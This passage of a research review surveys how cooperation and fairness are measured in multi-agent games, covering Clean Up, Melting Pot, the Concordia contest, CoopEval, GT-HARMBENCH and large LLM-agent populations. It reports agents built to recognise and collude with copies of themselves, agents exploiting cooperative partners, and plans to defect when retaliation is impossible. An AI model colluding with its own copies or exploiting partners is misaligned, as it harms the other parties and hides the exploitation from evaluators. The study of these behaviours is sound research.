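The Clean Up test of FCGrad used four agents, two of which always started near the waste and two near the orchard. Agents trained only on the group's average return had a Gini coefficient of 0.558, with one monopolising the apples while another mainly cleaned. FCGrad lowered the coefficient to 0.223 with a similar total harvest. A fixed weighted sum of the individual and group gradients reached 0.266, so most of the gain in equality came from including both returns in training, and FCGrad's rule for resolving conflicts between the gradients added a little more.

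Kim and Sycara counted only rewards from the game itself. Some other methods let agents that eat apples give part of their reward to agents that clean. Counting those gifts can make a group look more equal even if its cleaners never eat an apple.

None of these figures measures labour. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) does, with a contribution measure C and a mutual measure M. C is the number of cleaning actions per time step across all agents. M applies an equality formula to the agents' cleaning instead of their returns, so it is 0 if one agent does all the cleaning and 1 if every agent cleans the same amount.

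The experiment used two agents, and half of all cleaning attempts failed by design. The results below compare utilitarian agents, which learned from the average reward, with agents whose utility combined altruism and fairness.

| Measure | Altruism and fairness | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per time step | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Equality of returns | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Contribution, C | 0.30 | 0.28 |
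| Equality of cleaning, M | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The combined-preference pair and the utilitarian pair cleaned almost equally often, but the combined-preference pair shared the work and earned about 70% more. Both of its agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten training runs. In every utilitarian pair, one agent ended up cleaning while the other ate. When cleaning always worked, agents with the combined preference shared it in only six of ten runs.

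Wei and colleagues divide by 2(N − 1) when calculating the Gini coefficient, while Perolat and colleagues divide by 2N, so their equality scores are not directly comparable. With two agents, the newer formula doubles the Gini coefficient. The utilitarian pair's equality of 0.06 would be 0.53 under the older formula for the same harvests.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) also found that a fairer objective increased the harvest, in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. They trained groups of seven agents to maximise either the sum of expected returns or the sum of their logarithms, which corresponds to Nash welfare. The groups trained on logarithms reached about 120 apples an episode and divided them fairly evenly. Those trained on the sum of returns levelled off near 40. Only two of their agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

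During training, the logarithm gives more weight to gains by agents that expect to earn less. A 1-point increase for an agent that expects 5 points counts ten times as much as the same increase for an agent that expects 50. Agents trained on logarithms therefore have a strong reason to help whoever earns least. Under the plain sum, agents receive credit for apples that others would have eaten anyway, which makes it hard to learn which of their own actions helped.

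The fairer objective must have raised the total by helping an imperfect search, as the second objective may have done for Mittal and Deb. Whether fairness reduces the harvest depends on how well the learning works as well as on the game. Xu and colleagues used short episodes of 100 steps and note that apples were not truly scarce, so the advantage might not hold in harder versions of the game.

Measures of labour can also distinguish specialisation from free-riding, where an agent benefits from others' work without contributing. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested groups of five language-model agents over several trials of a related game, OpenCleanup. If fewer agents clean over time, the group may be dividing the labour better, or its members may be leaving the work to one another. The total waste cleared helps show which has happened. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cleaning fell only slightly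 and returns held up, which suggests specialisation. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, both cleaning and returns fell, which suggests free-riding.

### Zeros, negative returns and responsibility

Nash welfare works only when every return is positive. A single zero makes the product zero however much the other agents earn, and two negative returns multiply to a positive number. Fines can easily make returns negative in Clean Up. In the version used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), agents also lose a point each time they clean, so an agent that only cleans ends up below zero.

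Mohamed and colleagues avoid these problems by changing the formula:

Nash welfare = exp[(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log(1 + max(R<sub>i</sub> + c, 0))] − 1

The offset c is 0 in Clean Up. The added 1 prevents a single zero return from making the whole score 0. If four agents earn 100 points and one earns nothing, the ordinary geometric mean is 0 and the modified one is about 39. This is why the true-reward benevolent agents had a Nash welfare of 70 even though their poorest agent earned nothing.

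The size of the offset can change which group ranks first. Mohamed and colleagues used an offset of 5 in another game, Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door earns 10. Groups in which the same three agents always pulled the lever earned 17 points an episode. Groups that shared the lever role earned 13.1, partly because too few or too many agents often pulled.

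With the offset of 5, Nash welfare is higher for the groups that shared the role, at 7.5, than for those with fixed roles, at 7.0. With an offset of 50, the groups with fixed roles would score about 53.1, while those that shared the role would score at most 52.6, even if their members earned equal points. A large offset makes the differences between agents small relative to the numbers being multiplied, so Nash welfare tracks the total more closely.

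The equality formula also has problems when returns are low. If everyone gets nothing, it divides zero by zero, so equality is undefined for an outcome many readers would call perfectly equal. If the total return is negative, equality can exceed 1. For example, returns of −10 and 5 give 2.5.

Agents that harvest little can also score as fair when the formula works as intended. In Kim and Sycara's version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents harvested much less than FCGrad agents but had a slightly lower Gini coefficient, 0.087 against 0.093. It is harder to get high Nash welfare with a low harvest because the measure also rewards production, but a high value does not prove that agents care about one another. In Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest experiments, agents that received only a rescaled version of their own reward had the highest Nash welfare, 42.

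Group measures also do not show which agent was responsible for a result. An agent with a low return may have cleaned the river for everyone, done nothing, or started far from the apples. Recording each agent's cleaning rules out some of these explanations, but it does not show what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently.

Hughes and colleagues used Schelling diagrams, which plot what one player earns by cooperating or defecting for each number of cooperators among the others. For Clean Up, they drew the diagrams by training groups in which some agents could not clean. The diagrams confirm that an agent earns more by staying in the orchard as long as enough others clean. However, they compare types of behaviour, and assessing a particular agent would require putting it into otherwise identical groups. Agents that learned together may also have adapted to one another, so their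 shared results do not show how any one of them would treat unfamiliar partners.

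## Melting Pot and Concordia: tests with unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of games that tests trained agents with partners they have never met. Concordia later applied the same kind of test to language models.

### Focal agents and background populations

Melting Pot separates a game's map and rules, called the substrate, from the players. The agents under test, called focal agents, may train in the substrate for as long as their developers like. For the test, they join a background population of other trained agents. The substrate and the background population together make a scenario.

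Leibo and colleagues trained many background agents with special rewards to give them particular habits. In Clean Up, for example, some almost always clean the river, some only eat, and some clean only if enough other players do.

In resident scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and a few unfamiliar background players join them. In visitor scenarios, the focal agents are the minority and may have to adapt to the habits of the majority. In a universalisation test, copies of one focal agent fill every place to show what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

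The main score is the focal per-capita return:

score = total return of the focal agents / number of focal agents

This score leaves out the background players' payoffs. If three focal agents earn 90, 60 and 30 points, their average is 60, whether the four background players earn 100 points each or nothing. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) explains that the total return of all players would not work as a score for every game, because it is always zero when one side gains only what the other loses. The paper also expanded the collection from about 85 scenarios to more than 250 and added games in which players have different roles.

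Both papers suggest the background players' average return as a secondary measure, which can change the assessment considerably. Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms in two versions, a selfish one that maximised each agent's own return and a prosocial one that maximised the group's average. The prosocial agents had lower focal scores overall, partly because they had trained only with cooperative partners and were easy to exploit. But background players earned more on average when they met prosocial agents. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents had significantly higher focal scores than agents that moved at random.

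### From a market stall to a score

Concordia is software for simulations that run entirely in English text. It first appeared in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). A language model plays the game master, a role that *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) traces to tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Agents describe what they want to do, and the game master decides what happens and tells them what they observe.

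*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that used this software at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The contest had five substrates, in which merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

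Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the code around the model, which determined, for example, what the agent remembered and what it considered before acting.

In the haggling substrate, two to four merchants trade in a town called Fruitville. Each agent receives a life history, a personality and a social position that its developers could not see in advance. The game master describes the situation. The agent's code combines that description with the agent's memories in a prompt, and Gemma writes what the merchant says or does. The game master then works out the consequences, and play continues for several rounds.

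In one game, an agent playing a merchant called Maeve tried to sell bruised apples to another merchant, Linnea. Maeve said she had paid two coins per apple and would accept one and a half. She considered one coin too low and proposed one and a quarter, and the two eventually agreed on a sale. After a game, a scoring model gives each agent a score based on the outcome. The organisers rescaled these scores so that the lowest theoretically possible score in a scenario became 0 and the highest became 1.

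An invented example shows what such a score rewards. Suppose an apple costs the seller 2 coins and is worth 5 to the buyer, and each side's payoff is its profit. Every sale creates 3 coins of profit, and the price determines how the two sides split them. Two sellers each meet ten buyers.

| Asking price | Sales | Seller's profit | Buyers' profit | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 coins | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0.50 |
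| 4.5 coins | 7 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 0.58 |

The scores are based on a minimum profit of 0 and a maximum of 30, from ten sales at 5 coins. A seller must reach agreements to score above 0, so the score rewards some cooperation. But the seller with the higher score made fewer deals, created 21 coins of profit instead of 30, and left the buyers less than a quarter as much as the other seller did.

### How the contest ranked its entries

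The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The organisers tested them on 14 new scenarios, where the average rescaled score was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios.

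Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess based on comparisons between pairs of players. They also tried voting rules, which treat test results as ballots that rank the agents. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats by majority. Ranked Pairs accepts these majority results one at a time, starting with the most decisive, and skips any that contradict earlier ones. Another method treats each run of a scenario as a separate election instead of averaging the runs first.

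The top five agents by Elo then played one another and the baseline. The table gives each agent's position under four methods in the first round and by Elo in the final. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Separate runs | Final, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
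| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranked between second and thirteenth in the first round, depending on the ranking method. It came first in the final under every method the organisers tried. The first-round leader came last in the final under Elo, below the baseline, but fourth under the voting rules.

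The top agents were close in the first round. The leader had an Elo rating of 1588 and the eventual winner 1564, so on the usual Elo scale the leader should win about 53% of comparisons between them. In the final, a change of partners reversed their order, as in Axelrod's tournaments. The first-round leader was rated 1433 and the winner 1561, which would give the winner about 68% of comparisons.

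The developer of the winning agent, taehun_cgcal, designed it to look for common ground among the other agents while accounting for its own expected profit. The first-round leader chose from several personalities the one that would best counter its opponents. The winner's approach may have worked better against strong entries, but comparing two agents cannot establish that.

Agents did worst in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues estimate that each of these demands lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. They labelled the scenarios before the contest, so the results could not influence the labels. Still, the effects of the demands are hard to separate from those of the substrates. For example, every substrate except haggling has the persuasion label,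 so a low score for persuasion could reflect anything else that makes haggling easier.

### When a high return requires cooperation

Smith and colleagues say they designed the contest so that an agent does well if, and only if, it takes advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. Their theoretical protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who cooperate. The contest instead scored agents by their own returns, on the grounds that earning high returns required skilful cooperation. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the test scenarios included uncooperative partners and many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

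Whether the claim holds depends on how the partners respond. In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In one scenario, one focal agent visits seven unconditional cooperators, and Leibo and colleagues state that a rational visitor would aim to exploit them. In another, two unconditional cooperators join six focal agents.

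The table gives the expected payoff per encounter if players meet at random, with the focal agents' average first and the background players' second. In the actual game, players have some choice of partner.

| Focal agents' rule | One visitor, seven cooperators | Six residents, two cooperators | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 4, 2.57 | 1.86, 0.43 | 1 |
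| Cooperate only with other focal agents | 4, 2.57 | 3.29, 0.43 | 3 |

Unconditional defectors do well as visitors but poorly as residents, because residents mostly meet one another. Scoring both kinds of scenario is therefore enough to detect simple exploitation, but not to detect agents that cooperate with their own kind and exploit everyone else. These agents' focal score is at least as high as the unconditional cooperators' in every column, so their exploitation shows only in the background players' payoffs.

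Some contest entrants tried to build such recognition into their agents. Secret AIgent detected copies of itself to cooperate with them. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it expected any. They ranked 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, so the approach did not succeed in this contest, but an agent that recognised its copies more reliably could benefit from it.

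Counting everyone's points can also fail to expose exploitation. In Melting Pot's version of chicken, two players who play "dove" earn 3 points each, and two who play "hawk" earn nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 2. A hawk visiting a population of doves therefore raises the total in each encounter from 6 points to 7, while its partner loses a third of its payoff.

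When partners respond to exploitation by no longer cooperating, an agent has to cooperate to earn a high return. In another chicken scenario, the background players follow a version of grim trigger in which playing hawk counts as defection. Leibo and colleagues note that the best plan is probably to play dove until just before the end, then switch to hawk when it is too late for the others to retaliate. Agapiou and colleagues made the game end at a random time, which makes this plan much riskier.

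In Clean Up, what the focal agents should do depends on the background players. Three focal agents that join four dedicated cleaners should just eat. If the four background players switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, the focal agents do better by cleaning while the others eat. In a third scenario, a background player cleans only while at least two others do, so the focal agents have to keep two of their own cleaning the river to get its help.

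An average over all these scenarios reflects both cooperation and skill at finding easy targets. Reporting the scenarios separately, along with the background players' returns, would let readers tell the two apart.

### Cooperative agents that fail together

A low return with unfamiliar partners does not prove that an agent is uncooperative. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with more than one reasonable way to cooperate. In its simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Player 1's payoff comes first.

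| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to choose the same concert. Bach gives the larger total, 5 points to 4, while Stravinsky gives equal payoffs and leaves the worse-off player with more than Bach does. Alternating between the two concerts gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Each outcome is best under some welfare function, and none dominates another.

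If one agent aims for the largest total and the other for equality, they choose different concerts and both earn nothing. This can happen even if neither agent is selfish. Player 1 could give up its favourite, Bach, and choose Stravinsky to make the payoffs more equal, while player 2 gives up Stravinsky and chooses Bach to make the total larger.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives results for repeated play. One type of agent used a form of tit for tat that cooperates according to a chosen welfare function and punishes departures from it. When both agents used a welfare function that maximizes the total payoff, they averaged 3.97 and 1.01 points a round. When both used one that penalizes inequality, they averaged 2 each. Pairs with one agent of each kind averaged 0 each.

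The second type of agent had no explicit idea of fairness and learned with LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how an agent's learning affects its partner's. Agents trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34 points. When agents from separate training runs were paired (cross-play), they averaged only 1.30 and 0.70, because agents from different runs had settled on different concerts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from separate runs still cooperated.

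Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to another welfare function when their partner seemed to be following a different one. They tested these agents in a game where two players collect coins together or separately. A score of 1 meant that a pair had achieved the best result by at least one of the two welfare functions. One pair of agents with different fixed welfare functions scored 0.12. Making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

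But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. In the draft's version of the concert game, agents announce which welfare functions they accept and pick at random from those they have in common. If both accept both functions, player 1 averages 3 points and player 2 averages 1.5. If the other player stays flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the total, and player 2 can raise its own to 2 by accepting only equality. If both insist, they can end up with nothing, so choosing how flexible to be is itself a game of chicken.

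Melting Pot 2.0 includes a similar concert game, with payoffs of 3 for the player who gets their favourite and 2 for the other. Against a partner that always picks its own favourite, the focal agent scores highest by giving in. Against a partner that copies its last choice, it can insist on its own favourite every time. The focal score therefore rewards yielding to stubborn partners and taking advantage of accommodating ones. If the partner takes turns, the focal agent has to take turns as well to score highly.

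## CoopEval: language models matched against one another

Melting Pot and Concordia vary an agent's partners but keep the rules of each game the same. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also varies the rules. It matches six language models with one another in four social dilemmas, games in which selfish reasoning leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. The models play each game in its plain form and again with one of four mechanisms, which are additions to the rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a player who cares only about its own payoff.

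The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models, including copies of the same model, three times. The study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, covers more than 50,000 decisions.

### Four dilemmas and four mechanisms

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. In its public goods game, three players have 1 point each, and the pot of contributions grows by half.

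In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. At any matching price above 2, a seller can earn 1 more by undercutting the other by 1. If both keep reasoning this way, they end up at 2.

In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and the owner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. An owner who keeps everything after a full investment earns 20 and leaves the investor nothing.

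The prisoner's dilemma shows how each mechanism works. Repetition gives players a reason to consider how their current moves will affect later rounds, which Axelrod called the shadow of the future. After each round, the same two players have an 80% chance of playing again, and each sees the moves from the last three rounds.

In the reputation setting, players change partners every round but can see how each new partner behaved before. A player who defects may later face defection from new partners. Tewolde and colleagues tested a simple version that shows only the partner's own record and a fuller one that also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners. The extra records can help a player tell whether a partner defected to exploit a cooperator or to punish a defector.

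Mediation lets a player hand its move to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Against a partner who delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating without delegating. Delegating is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the partner does.

Contracts attach payments to moves and take effect only if every player signs. If a defector must pay its partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3. Cooperating earns 2 points whether the partner cooperates or defects, so it becomes the better move in both cases.

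The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted on the proposals, and the game used the proposal with the most approvals.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For reputation, this requires the fuller version, and where play repeats, it requires a high enough chance of another round. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem does not predict which mechanism will work best in practice.

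### Three ways to score a model

The simplest of CoopEval's three scores is a model's average payoff against all six models. This average treats all six as equally common partners, including any that are easy to exploit.

Another score uses replicator dynamics, which simulates evolution by making successful players more common. All six models start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation shifts population share from models that earn less against the current population to those that earn more. A model's score is its payoff against the final population.

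The two scores can disagree, as the three strategies from the opening example show. The table gives their points per 100-round match. The replicator dynamics use CoopEval's step size, with points per round as the payoff.

| Strategy | Average with equal shares | Payoff against the final population |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 235 | about 190 |
| Tit for tat | 233 | 300 |
| Always cooperate | 200 | 300 |

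Always defect starts with the highest average, and its share grows to about 35%. Meanwhile, always cooperate becomes rarer, which leaves fewer players to exploit. Tit for tat then overtakes always defect, which dies out. The final population is a little over three quarters tit for tat, and the rest is always cooperate.

The same thing happened to a real model, Qwen, in an example that Tewolde and colleagues give from the public goods game with contracts. Qwen ranked second best in the equal mix and second worst after replicator dynamics. The average is more relevant to someone who will meet a fixed mixture of models, while the evolutionary score is more relevant to someone who expects users to switch to whichever model earns most.

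CoopEval's remaining score, the deviation rating, comes from an imagined game in which each user picks a model to play for them. The method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of picks in which no user would gain by switching to one fixed model. It selects the strictest such equilibrium, where users would lose the most by switching, and ranks models by how little a user would lose by switching to them.

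Adding a copy of a model can change an average but does not change these ratings. If a second unconditional cooperator joins the three strategies above, the average for always defect rises from 235 to 301, while the average for tit for tat rises only from 233 to 250. This matters in CoopEval because the two versions of Gemini might behave very similarly.

All three scores measure a model's own payoff. A model's effect on its partners shows only indirectly, in the average across the whole group.

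### Results with and without mechanisms

The table gives average payoffs over the four games, rescaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The reputation column is for the simple version.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
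| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| **All models** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.70** | **0.80** |
| **All models, after replicator dynamics** | **0.02** | **0.99** | – | **1.00** | **1.00** |

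Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its moves, though in only about a fifth in the public goods game. As the most cooperative model, it therefore had the lowest own score. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 0.72 points, less than each player earns when both defect, while the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

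Contracts and mediation were the most effective mechanisms. One sound proposal was often enough for the whole group, so not every model had to be a good designer. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomised its move to remain unpredictable.

With contracts, models could also earn more than 1 on the rescaled measure. Full cooperation produces the largest total in all four games, so a model that averaged above 1 must have received more than an equal share. In the public goods game, both versions of Gemini averaged more than the 1.5 points each player gets under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Claude's figure is very uncertain, but the six models together averaged 1.44 points, close to the maximum,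 so most of the differences between them must come from payments between players.

Repetition worked well in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with rescaled averages of 0.89 and 0.77. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, the averages were only 0.36 and 0.33, partly because several models often defected in the first round.

Cooperation fell when partners changed every round. The overall average dropped from 0.59 under repetition to 0.32 under the simple version of reputation and 0.23 under the fuller one. Almost no cooperation remained in the traveller's dilemma. The models did punish defectors, but they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record yet, so a good reputation brought little benefit. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly, which would also explain why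 extra information made the results worse.

Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to three of the mechanisms, and cooperation increased under all three. They left out reputation because its changing partners make it hard to assign a payoff to each combination of models. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99. It rose because models that cooperated successfully with one another became more common and those that disrupted cooperation became rarer, not because any model learned. Without a mechanism, the same process eliminated GPT-4o and lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02.

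The two versions of Gemini did best overall. They had the two highest averages under repetition and contracts, though their lead under repetition was small compared with the uncertainty. GPT-4o had the worst deviation rating in every setting where Tewolde and colleagues calculated one. Under reputation, however, Qwen came first and Gemini without reasoning came last.

### What the instructions leave open

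CoopEval instructed every model to maximise its own total points, so it measures how well models do this when cooperation can help. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma played once follows that instruction, so CoopEval does not show that these models are selfish or would exploit a partner if a user gave them a different goal. Cooperation under a contract does not show concern for others either. The models' written reasoning most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by equilibrium play.

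*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models in a setting that leaves more room for other motives. It turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each structured as one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, two rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. A model advises each side separately. Its score is the share of scenarios in which the two choices together produce the highest total payoff.

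In the prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended cooperation to both sides in 98% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 75% and GPT-5.2 in 59%. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only a payoff matrix with neutral action names, all three figures fell to zero. A model's choices in abstract games like those in CoopEval are therefore poor evidence of what it would do in a situation with recognisable consequences.

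The models also responded to cues that leave the payoffs unchanged. Adding a trusted mediator who only recommended an action raised the average score across all games by 31 points. In theory, such advice cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting still gives a player a higher payoff. CoopEval's mediator, by contrast, plays the move itself.

Promises could also make results worse. In chicken, models often drove straight on after reading that the other side had signed a contract to swerve. Because both sides received such a message, crashes rose from 6% of scenarios to 38%.

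### Self-play and cross-play

Cobben and colleagues' main results come from self-play, with the same model advising both sides. The average score across 15 models was 61%. They then calculated cross-play scores by pairing different models' recorded answers, one for each side. This required no new games because the models had answered without knowing anything about their partners. CoopEval could not reuse answers this way in repeated games, where each move can depend on the partner's earlier moves.

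Cross-play scores were 6 percentage points lower on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most.

| Model | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35% | 39% |

Arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Suppose one model cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma and another in half of them. The first scores 100% with a copy of itself but 50% with the second, although its own choices don't change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 21 points in cross-play, yet it was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models. A low cross-play score can therefore reflect uncooperative partners, and an assessor needs to see each player's choices to find out who defected.

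Self-play can also make models look worse. In games like Bach or Stravinsky, scores were 6 points higher in cross-play than in self-play. Two copies of the same model often both insisted on their own favourite, while in pairs of different models it was more likely that one insisted and the other gave in.

Cobben and colleagues score outcomes by the total payoff, but the choice of welfare function made little difference. In 90% of scenarios, the same outcome was best whether judged by the total, the lower of the two payoffs or the Nash product. All the exceptions were in chicken, where the total can be as high when one player gives way as when both do, while the other two measures are higher when both give way.

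This agreement is due in large part to the choice of games. Most of the scenarios are fully symmetric, and each has only two players with two options. The choice of welfare function mattered more in Clean Up, where groups could divide a similar harvest in very different ways.

### Populations of hundreds of agents

CoopEval's games had two or three players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of 512 agents that played in groups of up to 64. Asking a language model for every move would have been expensive at this scale, so each model wrote strategies in advance, first describing each one in words and then turning the description into a program.

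The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for strategies that put the group first ("collective"), and half for ones that put the agent first ("selfish"). For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies of each kind. The choice of prompt had a large effect. In the public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated in 68% of possible situations with the collective prompt and in 8% with the selfish one.

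The agents played 20 rounds of three games. The public goods game doubled contributions before sharing them. In the collective risk game, every player received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, players harvested a resource that regrew more slowly if they took too much. After each round, the agents learned only how many players had cooperated, not which ones.

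Each agent represented a user who chose a model and one of the two attitudes. After playing several games, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. A few users changed at random. The table shows the average results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

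| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In groups of 64, imitation led to mostly selfish users and low welfare in all three games. GPT's selfish strategies alone made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

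Group size changes the incentives directly. A player who contributes 1 point to the public good gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to contain only collective users by chance. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, while a group of 64 almost never will. Groups made up only of cooperators can earn a lot, which gives other users a reason to copy them.

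Evolution increased cooperation in CoopEval because its mechanisms rewarded cooperation. In repeated games, a player could punish the partner who had defected, and mediators and contracts could remove the gain from defecting. The larger study also repeated its games, but its players could punish a defector only by harming everyone else in the group. Without a mechanism, evolution reduced cooperation in CoopEval, as it did in the larger study.

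Strategies written by language models can make aggression unprofitable in one-on-one play. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o write strategies for the repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. With the basic prompt and no noise, its aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, less than the 3.00 that the cooperative strategies averaged against one another.

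The two evolutionary simulations also differ in what users can copy. In CoopEval, users can change only the model, and every model has the same instruction to maximise its points. In the study of hundreds of agents, users can also switch from a collective instruction to a selfish one, so selection acts on the goals users give their agents as well as on the models' skill.

Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations of agents need institutions to support cooperation, and suggest reputation systems, communication and limits on what agents can do. But reputation looks the least promising of CoopEval's four mechanisms for the models it tested, and its evidence for contracts and mediation comes from groups of only two or three agents.

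## M3-Bench: scoring actions, messages and reasons as well as payoffs

A reputation system needs a record of how each agent behaved, and payoffs provide only part of it. Suppose one agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, while another plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If a test with a cooperative partner ends after nine rounds, both agents and their partners have 27 points each. The scores would differ only after a tenth round, when the first agent and its partner would have 30 points each, while the second agent would have 32 and its partner 27.

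Different behaviour can also produce the same scores over a complete match. An agent that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine ends with the same 32 points as one that defects only in the last round, and its partner ends with the same 27. But the early defector gives its partner nine rounds to respond, while the late one defects when no response is possible. To detect such differences, *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on their moves, their messages and the reasons they give.

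### Twenty-four games and three kinds of evidence

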